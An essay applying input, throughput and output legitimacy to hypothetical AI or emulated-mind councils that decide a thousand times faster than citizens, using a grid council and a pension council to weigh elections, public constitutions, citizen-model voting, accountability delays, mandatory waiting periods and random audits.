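# Input, throughput and output legitimacy for governing bodies too fast for citizens to follow

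## What are the three kinds of legitimacy, and what is a council too fast to follow?

Legitimacy, in political science and political philosophy, is the right of a governing body to rule. An occupying army may have the power to collect taxes and close newspapers, but hardly anyone thinks it has the right to. Political scientists who study modern governments usually trace this right to citizens' part in decisions (input legitimacy), the quality of the procedure by which officials decide (throughput legitimacy), or the results (output legitimacy). Most of the literature that uses all three terms concerns the European Union (EU), whose institutions hold a good deal of power but are distant from voters. The same terms can be applied to a council of software minds, which is distant from its citizens because it thinks and decides far faster than they do.

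"Legitimacy" can also mean the belief of the governed that a body has the right to rule, which surveys can measure and which is usually called perceived legitimacy. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Vivien Schmidt (2019) distinguishes normative theories, which set out the criteria a political system must meet, from empirical theories, which look at opinion polls, votes and public debate to find out whether citizens consider it legitimate. Skilful propaganda may persuade citizens that a government has the right to rule when it does not, and a rumour may make them distrust a scrupulous government.

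Belief in a government's legitimacy still matters. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argued that people who hold this belief feel bound to obey policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily escape the penalty. Without it, a government would either fail to get much done or have to turn its country into a police state. It follows, he argued, that the more a policy interferes with life, liberty or property, the stronger the justification it needs. But the belief can have these effects whether or not it is true. If citizens gladly obey a very fast council, it can govern easily, but their obedience doesn't show that it should govern.

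### By, of, for and with the people

The terms "input" and "output" come from systems theory. In 1965, David Easton described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support and produces decisions and actions. According to Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Easton said little about what happens inside the system. He used the term "throughput" only for the practices of bureaucracies.

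Scharpf turned input and output into grounds for a right to rule. He traces his use of the idea to a work of 1970, and in *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) he applied it to Europe, where national governments were losing the capacity to solve problems and, he argued, losing democratic legitimacy as a result. On his definition, a government has input legitimacy if its processes generally respond to the preferences that the governed express, and output legitimacy if its policies are generally effective solutions to problems that the governed share.

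Both definitions concern trust in institutions. For Scharpf, good results alone do not give a ruler the right to rule. He placed output legitimacy in a tradition that runs from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the *Federalist Papers*, which warned against both tyrannical majorities and self-serving governors. That tradition calls for divided powers, independent courts and central banks, and a bill of rights. It also calls for a government that can act, and Scharpf pointed out that these two aims conflict, because every additional safeguard gives somebody a veto. A body that produced excellent results with no safeguards would therefore meet only half of his standard. Schmidt's definition similarly requires government to serve the common good and stay within the norms of the community.

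Both authors tie the terms to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. "For" corresponds to output. "By" and "of" both belong to input, and Schmidt separates them: government by the people means that citizens elect officials who carry out their will, and government of the people means that those who represent the citizens are people like themselves. She then adds a preposition of her own. Government *with* the people is the consultation of organised groups while officials are still working on a decision, and it forms part of throughput legitimacy, her name for the quality of everything that happens between input and output. She proposed this as a general category in 2010, developed it in 2013, and by 2019 was judging it by five criteria:

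- Efficacy: officials make decisions and carry them out competently and without waste, whether or not the policy then works.
- Accountability: officials explain what they did to a forum that can judge them and can reward or punish them.
- Transparency: citizens and their representatives can find out what officials decided and how they arrived at it.
- Inclusiveness: officials bring in all the groups with an interest and keep a balance among them.
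- Openness: officials are willing to deal with any group that wants a say.

Schmidt regards efficacy as a technical standard and the other four as normative ones. The line between throughput and input is also unclear in places. A trade union's letter-writing campaign is input, but if officials invite the same union to a closed drafting meeting to balance the views in the room, Schmidt counts its presence as throughput.

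### What can make up for what

Schmidt argues that the three kinds of legitimacy do not have equal weight. Good results may offset thin participation, and ample participation may legitimate a policy that does not work very well. Good procedure cannot make up for bad results or for citizens' lack of a voice, however competent, accountable and open the officials are. Bad procedure, however, harms all three kinds of legitimacy. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal damaged trust in the Commission's procedures, overshadowed achievements such as its work on enlarging the EU, and helped opponents argue that the EU was undemocratic.

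If the rule holds, it seems to help a council that citizens cannot follow. Such a council would presumably be weak on participation, but the rule appears to let it make up for this with good results.

Scharpf, from whom Schmidt took two of her three terms, accepted that trade-offs exist but denied that, in national democracies, performance on one dimension could fully substitute for a deficit on another. His view is compatible with Schmidt's if "offset" means "reduce" and not "cancel", which is probably the safest reading. That reading leaves open how much participation must remain, which a fast council would need to know.

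Another difficulty is that Schmidt words the rule largely in terms of perception. She writes of the "sense of legitimacy in citizens" and of what people may see as a fair exchange. Evidence about perceptions can help show whether people accept a body's rule, but an argument that the body has a right to rule must also show that they have good reason to accept it. Schmidt also says that she is assessing the EU's activities and taking its authority as given, on the assumption that it has slowly acquired that authority in one policy area after another. A council set up last month has no such history.

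She also argues that procedure is indispensable, above all in bodies that are far from the voters and whose results stay uncertain for some time. A fast council would certainly be far from the voters and, depending on its job, its results might stay uncertain too.

### A council at a thousand times human speed

A fast council is a governing body whose officials think much faster than humans do. They might be emulated people, meaning software copies of particular human minds that run faster than a brain, or AI systems that are not copies of anyone. The speed-up factor is the number of hours of thought the council gets per hour of clock time. Subjective time is time as the officials experience it, which equals clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor. For an AI system that may experience nothing, an hour of thought can mean the work a human official would do in an hour.

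No known government has set up a fast council, and nobody has yet copied a human mind into software. The nearest real case is Diella, an AI system that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a member of his cabinet in September 2025. He announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, Reporter.gr reported in *Ράμα*, and his government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. He argued for it on the basis of results, saying in an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. A year later the state agency that had built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers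 to annul the decrees behind the appointment, because it could not review the decrees on the grounds they had chosen. The court also warned that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News's *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The full ruling followed on 9 November and left Diella with the title of minister, but according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a majority of the judges described it as a program without legal capacity, an instrument for processing procurement data and not a minister in the legal sense; two judges dissented.

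No real council comes close to this speed, so the argument has to use invented figures. With a speed-up factor of 1,000, which is a round number and not a forecast, the council experiences almost seventeen hours in one minute of clock time and 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one clock day.

Suppose that the members debate continuously for one clock day, one speaker at a time, and that citizens can play back the 24,000-hour recording at normal speaking pace. Hearing it all would take 2.7 years without sleep, or a little over eight years at eight hours a day. Reading would be quicker, but at 150 spoken words a minute the transcript runs to 216 million words, and a person who reads 250 words a minute would need 600 days and nights to finish it. Emulated officials might need rest. If they debated for only eight of every twenty-four subjective hours, there would be a third as much to hear,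 which is still far too much. Even a listener who never slept would not catch up, because by the time she had heard the first day's debate, the council would have held about a thousand more days of debate.

Three thousand citizens, each listening for eight hours a day, could together keep pace with the council. That is a small number in a country of millions, but each citizen would hear only one three-thousandth of the argument.

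### Four ways to lose track of a government

Speed is only one reason citizens may be unable to follow a governing body, and the others are familiar from ordinary governments. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because their remedies differ.

When the problem is speed, the council thinks or decides faster than citizens can follow. It can fix this by publishing its record and delaying the decision until people have caught up, though some decisions can't wait that long.

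Volume is the amount citizens have to follow, which can be too much even if every item is simple and arrives slowly. The EU's officials think at normal human speed, yet Schmidt reports that the Commission puts so many documents online that the information overload has reduced transparency. Waiting does not help, because the documents keep accumulating. A council would have to make fewer decisions, or citizens would have to appoint more readers.

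Difficulty is a different problem from speed or length. A person who doesn't know the mathematics will not follow a proof however slowly someone reads it out, and a short argument can be as hard as a long one. Only a better explanation could help, and some reasons may stay beyond a citizen's reach however well they are explained. Whether that is worse than officials hiding their reasons is a separate question.

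Finally, secrecy is a choice, since officials could publish their reasons. Schmidt's example is the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to eurozone states in trouble. It argues that if it published the reasons for its investment decisions, the markets would profit at the expense of the state it was helping. For Schmidt, much depends on whether secrecy prevents something worse or covers up decisions that officials would find hard to defend. The remedy is publication, but it adds to the volume of material that citizens have to follow.

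A fast council need not be secretive at all. It could broadcast every word and still be impossible to follow.

### The grid council and the pension council

Speed can serve two purposes. A council can think for longer about a few decisions, or it can make a great many. The trade is simple arithmetic if it takes its decisions one after another:

subjective hours per decision = 24 × speed-up factor ÷ decisions per clock day

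Imagine a country of ten million people with two such councils, both running at 1,000 times human speed. The grid council manages the electricity network. It makes 500 decisions a day, such as which power stations to run, which lines to shut down for repair and whom to cut off in an emergency, and the results show within hours. The pension council sets the rules for state pensions. It issues one rule a month, and the results show over decades. The country also has a citizens' panel that can examine 20 decisions a day.

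| | Grid council | Pension council |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 a day | 1 a month |
| Subjective time per decision | 48 hours | about 82 years |
| Share the panel can examine | 4% | all |
| Results visible | within hours | over decades |

A human council taking 500 decisions a day, one after another, would have less than three minutes for each. The grid council has two subjective days for each, so its decisions need not be hasty, but there are too many to follow. The panel leaves 480 unexamined every day and would need 25 years to work through one year's decisions.

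The panel has the opposite problem with the pension council. It can take up every rule on the day it appears, but it cannot review the reasoning, because a human would need 82 years to listen to one month of the council's continuous debate. The results will not show soon whether the rules are good either, because a worker who starts paying in at 25 and retires at 65 will have lived under 480 successive rules before she draws her first pension. By Scharpf's corollary, this council also needs the stronger justification of the two, since its rules affect nearly everyone's income, while most power line repairs do little harm to anyone.

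We will assume that the officials of both councils are honest and keep to their mandate. They take no bribes, do not seek more power, and publish only what is true. This assumption is generous, but it isolates one problem. If the officials were corrupt, the ordinary case against corruption would apply, and their speed would only make them harder to catch. If they are honest, any remaining doubt about their right to rule must come from citizens being unable to follow them. The citizens themselves, however, have no guarantee that their councils are honest. They have only the published record, which they cannot get through, and a panel that sees 20 decisions a day.

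## How much say could citizens keep?

Input legitimacy rests on several things citizens do. They authorise a governing body, set its goals and choose its members. Between elections they tell it what they want and expect it to respond, and they can remove it if it fails them. When a council runs a thousand times faster than its citizens, some of these acts take the same effort however many decisions it makes, while others take more effort with every decision.

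### What one vote covers

Suppose citizens elect both councils every four years. Between elections, the officials live through 4,000 subjective years. In that time, the grid council makes about 730,000 decisions and the pension council issues 48 rules. A citizen who spent one minute on each grid decision would need more than eight hours a day for the whole term, but she could read all 48 pension rules in a few weekends.

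| Time between elections | Subjective time for officials | Grid decisions per vote | Pension rules per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4,000 years | about 730,000 | 48 |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | about 183,000 | 12 |
| 30 days | about 82 years | 15,000 | 1 |
| 35 hours | 4 years | about 730 | fewer than 1 |

In the bottom row, officials serve a four-year term measured in their own time. Citizens would have to vote every day and a half, and each vote would still cover about 730 grid decisions. But with a monthly vote, they could accept or reject every pension rule.

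Voters in ordinary democracies also cast one vote for thousands of decisions, most of which they never hear about. Human engineers already run electricity networks without asking households which line to repair, so a grid council would take little influence away from citizens. Pension rules are different, because parliaments debate them and people march in the streets over them. The pension council's speed is no reason to give up that influence, because the council could still choose to leave time for objections before a rule took effect.

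Electing individual members would need new rules. Candidates running at full speed would live through 115 subjective years in a six-week campaign. The electoral authority could run them at human speed until polling day, but an emulated official who won in January would live another thousand years by the next January, and voters could not know whether she still held the views that won her the seat. Restarting her every month from a copy made on election day would restore those views, but it would also erase whatever she had learned in office.

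Citizens can still remove a council as long as humans control the machines, but removal is slow and applies to the council as a whole. If citizens needed 60 days to organise a vote, the grid council would make another 30,000 decisions in the meantime and the pension council would issue two more rules. The power to remove a council may or may not be enough to protect citizens from domination.

Speed could make it easier for a governing body to respond to citizens between elections. If one citizen in a hundred wrote to the grid council every day, it would receive 100,000 letters a day, and reading them at five minutes each would take about a third of its 24,000 subjective hours. But having their letters read would not give citizens any power. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) borrow Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which classes non-binding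 consultation as tokenism, and they want the designers of every scheme to state its rung. A charter could move the letters up the ladder by obliging the council to change a practice, or put it to a vote, once enough people complain.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives a reason to build in such a duty. It argues that democratic legitimacy depends on people being able to comment on what a government is doing now and withdraw their consent, as well as shape its future actions. It therefore proposes collecting individual reports about AI systems already in use, so that the public can raise problems together. The method suits the grid council. One household's complaint about a power cut comes too late to prevent it, but ten thousand complaints might show that the cuts keep falling on the same districts, and the council could change its practice by the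 next day.

Citizens working at human speed can still adopt a founding charter, define the council's mandate, set its targets, fix the date its authority expires and decide whether to renew it. None of these acts takes more effort when the council makes 730,000 decisions rather than 48. The grid council's citizens lose influence over particular decisions, except the few their panel takes up, while the pension council's citizens can keep that influence. The loss comes from the number of decisions, which speed makes possible but does not require.

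### A constitution written by the public

If the grid council's citizens have their say mainly through its charter, it matters who writes the charter. The nearest existing proposal concerns AI models in general. Constitutional AI, a method developed by the company Anthropic, trains a model on a constitution, which is a list of principles in plain language. The model criticises and revises its own answers to fit the principles, and further training rewards answers that conform to them. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a company's principles cannot give AI systems legitimate authority, because no political community helped make them. He wants citizens to write the constitution and the law to make developers train every powerful model in the country on it.

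The drafting would follow a pattern that constitutional scholars compare to an hourglass. After a public education campaign, anybody could contribute ideas at hearings, in assemblies or online. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then write the text, with limited publicity so that they could bargain frankly. The public would debate the draft and decide whether to ratify it, perhaps by referendum. An "AI Court" would hear complaints that a system had breached the constitution, and developers would use its rulings to train later models. Human minds can't be trained on a text this way, so emulated officials would presumably swear to uphold the constitution, as judges do.

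There is some evidence that public authorship changes a constitution's content. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles, which the researchers cut down to 75. The result overlapped with the company's own constitution by only about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it did as well on language and reasoning tasks and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) criticises the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for not mentioning this trial, and argues that a company can be fully open about its principles without having any democratic authority for them. The trial showed that ordinary people can supply usable principles,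 but it did not test authorisation, because a thousand people invited by a company cannot adopt anything on behalf of a country.

A public process is also open to sabotage. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a similar process and found that the constitution stayed stable even if half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the seats on the deliberating body went to people acting in good faith. Real saboteurs may be more inventive than simulated ones, but the result suggests that much depends on who sits on that body.

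Abiri accepts that, under his scheme, public principles do little to explain a single decision, courts would struggle to review one, and developers cannot keep retraining models already in use. Human judgment enters only "at a foundational level", which leaves much unsettled for a body that takes 730,000 decisions between elections.

### What approving a principle approves

Imagine citizens have ratified a charter that requires the grid council to share emergency power cuts fairly. One winter evening demand exceeds supply, and the council has to cut off 50,000 homes for two hours. It could rotate the cuts so that every district loses the same number of hours over a year. It could spare districts where many frail people live alone, or cut power where it would do the least economic damage. People could sincerely defend each of these as fair, and citizens did not choose between them when they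 ratified the charter.

One answer is that they did not need to. People often authorise a procedure and accept whatever comes out of it, as when two companies agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's ruling. In *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), an agent may authorise a procedure instead of each decision, but the authorisation covers only its declared scope, and consent in one domain does not carry over into another. On this view, the council had authority to choose among the three readings because the charter gave it the job of running the grid in an emergency. It would have had no authority to use power cuts to punish people who had not paid their taxes, however fairly it distributed the cuts.

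We can learn almost nothing about what citizens wanted from a principle that permits all three policies. They have given the council permission to decide, but the council chooses the policy itself. How much authority a ratified principle gives a decision seems to depend on how much the principle rules out. A useful test is whether citizens could describe in advance a decision that would breach it. "Share the cuts fairly" nearly fails this test. "No household goes without power for more than six hours a year" passes easily, and citizens can check it by timing their own outages. Targets like this therefore give particular decisions more of the citizens' authority than statements of values do. But they are also rigid. An unforeseen storm could make the six-hour limit impossible to meet, or force the council to neglect a hospital in order to meet it.

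Interpretation makes the problem worse over time. American judges have interpreted their constitution for more than 230 years, slowly enough for citizens to debate each major ruling and sometimes amend the text in response. The grid council experiences that much subjective time in under three months. After a year, its understanding of "fairly" may rest on a thousand subjective years of its own precedents. Honest officials might reason well at every step and still reach a meaning that few who voted for the word would recognise.

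Abiri's court would help here, since one ruling can settle a whole class of cases. Beltoft and colleagues also suggest recording which provisions people agreed on. They would mark a provision as settled if nobody raised a material objection, as contested if groups still disagreed about values after informed deliberation, and as underdetermined if the drafters deliberately left it open. A contested provision would carry a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing. The grid council's charter would show the rival readings of "fairly" side by side, so that citizens would at least know what they had left undecided. The council could follow the main wording during an emergency and put the question back to the public when there was time. This only works for disagreements that somebody foresaw.

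The pension council needs such devices less. A principle like fairness between generations is at least as vague as fairness in power cuts, and each rule takes money from somebody. But the council makes only one rule a month, so citizens can vote on each rule instead of relying on having approved the principle.

### Authority that runs out

A council with no end date stays in office until people organise against it, and when it moves too fast for citizens to follow, their silence may only mean that they have not caught up. If its authority instead expires after a fixed period, the council must win a new vote to stay in office. The case for an expiry date follows from the point in *The Axiom of Consent* that a delegation's persistence alone does not show that people still authorise it.

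Renewal also eases a difficulty about the founding. Beltoft and colleagues, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, point out that the authority that would legitimate a founding process cannot exist before the founding, so somebody without a mandate has to decide who takes part and how. An elected parliament that set up a fast council under an existing constitution would largely avoid this, although it would still choose the wording of the question. Citizens who turned eighteen after the founding vote would still not have approved the council's charter, but they could vote at the first renewal, when everyone would have seen how the council had applied it. If the charter also recorded minority wordings, voters could switch to one of them instead of only voting yes or no.

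But a renewal vote is a real choice only if citizens can realistically say no. The grid has to keep running after the expiry date, so the country would have to keep human engineers who could take over, and pay for them even in the years when it did not need them. *The Axiom of Consent* holds that any honest description of a delegation includes the cost of revoking it. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a 2023 speech, the security technologist Bruce Schneier was not worried about people forgetting how to drive, but he was worried about them forgetting how to run a democracy. Ending the pension council would be easier, since its rules could stay in force while parliament took over. But that also means dismissing the council would not undo what it had done unless each rule had its own expiry date.

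### Consulting models of the citizens

Citizens who cannot keep up with 500 decisions a day could perhaps have software that knows their views vote for them. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. Schneier imagined an AI in everyone's pocket that votes thousands of times a day, but he went on to argue that AI should draw people into democracy, not replace them. For the grid council, ten million such agents would cast five billion votes a day without taking any of their owners' time.

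In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict what citizens would say by comparing them with a real exercise. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt the building of two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed them before they received any information, after they had studied the arguments, and after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 agents with each of six language models, gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent, and took the agents through similar stages.

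Of the real respondents who took a side, 57.0% initially favoured resuming construction of the reactors. Among the agents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Support on the real panel was 59.3% after study and 59.2% after discussion, and the panel recommended finishing the reactors. All six sets of agents ended with a majority for halting construction, so a government that consulted any of these models would have received the opposite advice. The agents' debates looked reasonable, but agents that never saw one another's contributions finished within nine percentage points of those that debated. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore had little to do with what the other agents said.

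This was a hard test, because each agent had only five facts about its respondent and the simulated debate was much thinner than the real one. Models given more information about each person have done better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which agents built from interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a large social survey 86% as well as those people matched their own earlier answers. Such scores can overstate how well models copy individuals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it against the same person in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.748. A model that knew only demographic facts such as age, income and party scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation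 between people's answers and their models' answers averaged about 0.20, so the models were poor at predicting how people would differ from one another. Individual errors did not cancel out in the totals either, as the models' average answer was about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average.

Better models may close these gaps, so it is worth supposing that one day the forecasts are perfect. Would they then count as input?

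The case for forecasting what citizens want rests on responsiveness, which Scharpf's definition of input legitimacy requires. A council that knew exactly what people wanted could respond much better than one that found out every four years. Even Revel and Pénigaud (2025), who oppose replacing voting with AI, grant in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a majority vote gives only an imperfect picture of what a people wants. For most grid decisions, a council without a forecast would know nothing about citizens' wishes.

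However, correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as having their permission. If a man drives off in his neighbour's car without asking, she has not lent it to him, even if he was right that she would have said yes. Asking would also have let her say no, perhaps for a reason that occurred to her only then. A forecast is evidence of her preferences, and sometimes very good evidence, but consent is an act she has not performed. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a medical version, in which a clinic tests treatments on a software model of a patient called Diego and then acts on Diego himself, who becomes an object of prediction instead of a participant. It warns that policymakers could treat simulated publics in the same way.

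*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested more than 50,000 AI personas as stand-ins for people who had abstained, but acknowledged that abstaining often sends a powerful message. An AI that votes in their place removes that message. Revel and Pénigaud add that one person, one vote makes equality visible to everyone, whereas nobody could verify that a language model had given each person's views equal weight. Schneier objects that people form their preferences by learning, arguing and negotiating with one another. If he is right, a citizen who never has to decide anything may never form the opinion her model is meant to predict.

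I think the objections show that forecasts cannot give a council its authority, but forecasts can still guide how it uses that authority. Doctors treating an unconscious patient ask what she would have wanted because she cannot tell them, but they would be wrong to rely on a guess once she woke up. The grid council is like those doctors when it has seconds to decide whom to cut off. Its authority comes from the charter, and a good forecast helps it use that authority as citizens would wish. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) sets sensible terms for this: the people concerned should help design the simulation, see its results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest them. The pension council always has a month to ask its citizens, so it would be wrong to rely on a forecast instead.

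Emulated copies of citizens would complicate matters, since a copy might be a person who could give real consent, but only on its own behalf. A fresh copy could consider a question for a subjective hour in 3.6 seconds and would probably answer much as the original would. A copy that ran alongside the council for a calendar year would have lived a thousand subjective years, and might no longer answer as the citizen would.

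An agent that the citizen controls is the strongest candidate for real input. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes agents that people could adapt to their own preferences and habits and that might vote on their behalf. Appointing or dismissing one is an act by the citizen, much like signing or revoking a power of attorney. Over four years, however, the agent would vote on some 730,000 grid decisions, and its owner could check only a handful. Her instructions would be general, perhaps to vote for whatever is fair, and the agent would have to work out what she meant.

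## How much fair procedure could survive?

A citizen who has no say in a decision can still care how officials reached it. She can expect them to know their job, hear the people affected, explain themselves and answer for their mistakes. Schmidt's five criteria for throughput legitimacy cover these expectations. Speed helps with work officials do on their own, such as deliberating and writing reports. It helps much less where people outside the council have to respond.

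### Efficacy

Efficacy gains the most from speed. How quickly and well an office runs doesn't determine whether its policies succeed, so we can credit a fast council with great efficacy without assuming anything about its results.

The EU has gained some of its speed by cutting debate short. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states' ministers often settle a law early, in small meetings known as trilogues. According to Schmidt, the share of laws that took this fast track rose from 28% in 1999–2004 to 80% in 2004–2009. Parliament debated less, smaller party groups lost influence, and outsiders found it harder to see who had agreed to what.

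A fast council would not have to make this bargain among its own members. The grid council has two subjective days for each decision, which is enough to hear every member. It could even require unanimity. That rule has often delayed or deadlocked the EU's member states, but thirty subjective days of deadlock in the council would last 43 minutes of clock time.

These gains stop where people have to carry out the decisions. Repair crews still drive to a fallen power line at the speed limit, and pension clerks have to learn each new rule before they can apply it.

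### Accountability at two speeds

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences.

A fast council could easily explain its decisions. If the grid council spent one subjective hour explaining each of its 500 daily decisions, it would use about 2% of its time, whereas a human ministry would struggle to justify that many.

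A panel member who pauses for ten seconds between questions gives an emulated official almost three hours to prepare her next answer. An honest official would use the time to check her facts, so she might answer better than a human minister. Her memory is a bigger problem. If the panel asks about a decision from the previous week, she has to recall something she did 19 subjective years ago. The council could save a copy of her at the moment of each decision and let the copy testify, which no human institution can do. But the panel can ask about only 20 of each day's 500 decisions.

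Bovens counts a fine, a resignation, a veto and public disgrace among the possible consequences. He holds that being held to account differs from merely providing information because sanctions are possible, whether or not anyone imposes them. Citizens can still impose sanctions as long as they control the machines, but the sanctions reach the officials late. If the panel finds an official at fault a week after the event, the grid council has already made 3,500 more decisions, perhaps repeating the mistake in some of them.

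Financial markets show how long the lag can become when machines act faster than people can investigate. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of the two federal market regulators published their joint report 147 days later. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was sentenced in 2020.

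Much of the delay comes from the investigation itself. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who holds that accountability includes establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility. The grid council could shorten that work by handing over complete records of its own conduct, which no single participant in the 2010 market had. Human investigators would still have to check them. If they took 147 days to investigate a serious power failure, the council would make another 73,500 decisions and experience about 400 subjective years before they reported.

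Exchanges and regulators deal with this lag through trading halts. People decide in advance how far prices can move, and computers stop trading for a fixed time as soon as prices move further. The halt doesn't depend on anyone understanding what has gone wrong. During the flash crash, such a rule on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a leading share-index future for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Regulators extended halts to individual shares within weeks of the crash. Under the present market-wide rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 at most times of the trading day stops American share trading for 15 minutes.

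A council's charter could contain a similar rule. For example, if the grid council cut off more than 100,000 homes within an hour, its powers could lapse until the panel had met. The halt would have to be long enough for humans to act, since a five-second pause would give the council 83 subjective minutes to reconsider but would be too short for the panel to do anything. A power network, unlike an exchange, also has to keep running during a halt, so the halt would work only as well as the engineers or standing instructions that took over. The pension council could easily fall back on last month's rules.

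Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the parts of accountability normally make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank that explains itself poorly, for example, may still have to testify before a legislature that can replace its leaders. But when a governing body is far more capable than its overseers, he argues, information, questioning and sanctions fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the body does. Speed alone does less damage, because the panel can still evaluate the 20 decisions it takes up each day, and the whole process works for those. For the rest, the council publishes an explanation and nobody responds to it.

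### Publishing a record and using it

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe transparency as a way for the public to compare what officials say with what they do. That requires a published record and someone to use it. The grid council can publish its record with almost no effort, but if it debates without a break, one decision produces about 432,000 words of transcript, which take a person 29 hours to read. The panel would need 72 full-time readers to read the full record of the council's 20 daily decisions.

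Reading everything would be expensive but possible. About 1,800 full-time readers could cover all 500 decisions, and governments employ far more people than that to collect taxes. But each reader would know only a few decisions well, so none would see a pattern across hundreds of them, such as one district always losing power first.

Summaries would help. If the council wrote 300 words about each decision, a day's summaries would take ten hours to read, so a newspaper could split them between two reporters. The reporters could ask for the full record whenever something looked odd, and the panel could check a few summaries against the transcripts. But even honest officials would be choosing what to mention from a debate that hardly anybody else had read.

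A duty to publish everything can also move discussion out of official meetings. Schmidt reports that secrecy has helped the EU's ministers reach compromises, and that when the rules required more public debate, negotiators often did their business over lunch or in the corridors. Fast officials would need very little unrecorded time to do the same, since one minute would give them time for almost 17 hours of discussion at human speed.

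Even a well-used record does not amount to accountability. Bovens points out that transparency does not oblige any particular forum to examine what officials publish. Schmidt and Wood add that officials may give an account and people may discuss it without anything happening as a result.

### Making the council wait

Inclusiveness and openness depend on people being able to reach officials before they decide. The grid council makes a decision about every three minutes. A tenants' association can't comment on a draft in that time, but an electricity company with its own AI systems could. If the council listened to whoever replied, it would hear mostly from those who could afford such systems.

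Balanced participation is already hard to achieve at human speed. Schmidt and Wood describe Coen and Katsaitis's finding that think tanks were by far the most common participants in the European Parliament's committee hearings. They also describe Kröger's finding that Brussels interest groups, particularly those concerned with poverty and the environment, were rather remote from their members at home. A representative with three minutes to answer the grid council would have no time to consult her members.

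The obvious remedy is to make the council wait. If the pension council had to publish each draft rule and allow 30 days for objections, the wait would last 82 subjective years for officials running at full speed, but only a month for the country. The officials need not spend 82 years idle, because the council could pause them, run them at human speed or set them to work on later rules.

If the council kept working on the draft during the 30 days, it would surely find improvements in its 82 subjective years of thinking, and citizens would be objecting to a text it had already abandoned. If every change restarted the 30 days, the rule might never pass. The charter could instead freeze the draft until the deadline and then allow one revision in response to the objections.

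Rost describes a waiting period of this kind in the EU. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. If the objections carry at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must review its proposal, but it may keep it unchanged. Objections from twelve parliaments reached the threshold for the first time in 2012, over Monti II, a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among member states' governments, but did not accept the parliaments' objections. Rost cites Fabbrini and Granat, who argue that the parliaments had mostly criticised the proposal's political merits and not its effect on subsidiarity.

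Eight weeks was evidently long enough for a dozen parliaments to read a proposal and respond to it. The delay may not have given them any power, though, since the Commission could have gone ahead anyway. For the same reason, a 30-day consultation on pension rules might produce thousands of thoughtful objections and no change. Bovens would not call the consultation accountability, because citizens would be speaking before the decision instead of judging it afterwards. But he does count a forum's power to block a decision as a consequence officials can face, so a parliament that could veto the rules at the end of the 30 days would hold the pension council to account.

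Waiting does much less for the grid council. Planned repairs could perhaps wait eight weeks, but the panel examines 20 decisions a day while 500 arrive, so by the end of that time it would have a backlog of 26,880. However long the delay, 96% of decisions would take effect unexamined, because waiting does not increase the number the panel can examine each day. If the country hired the 1,800 readers, a delay of a few days would become useful, since somebody would read each file in that time. Emergency cuts could not wait even that long, but the council could consult the public once or twice a year about its general practice for them, such as how it rotates the cuts between districts.

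### What a random audit can find

A panel that can't examine every decision should choose its 20 at random. If it chose the ones that looked suspicious, it would learn little about the others. It could make the draw in public after the council had published the day's decisions, so everyone could see that neither the panel nor the council had picked the 20.

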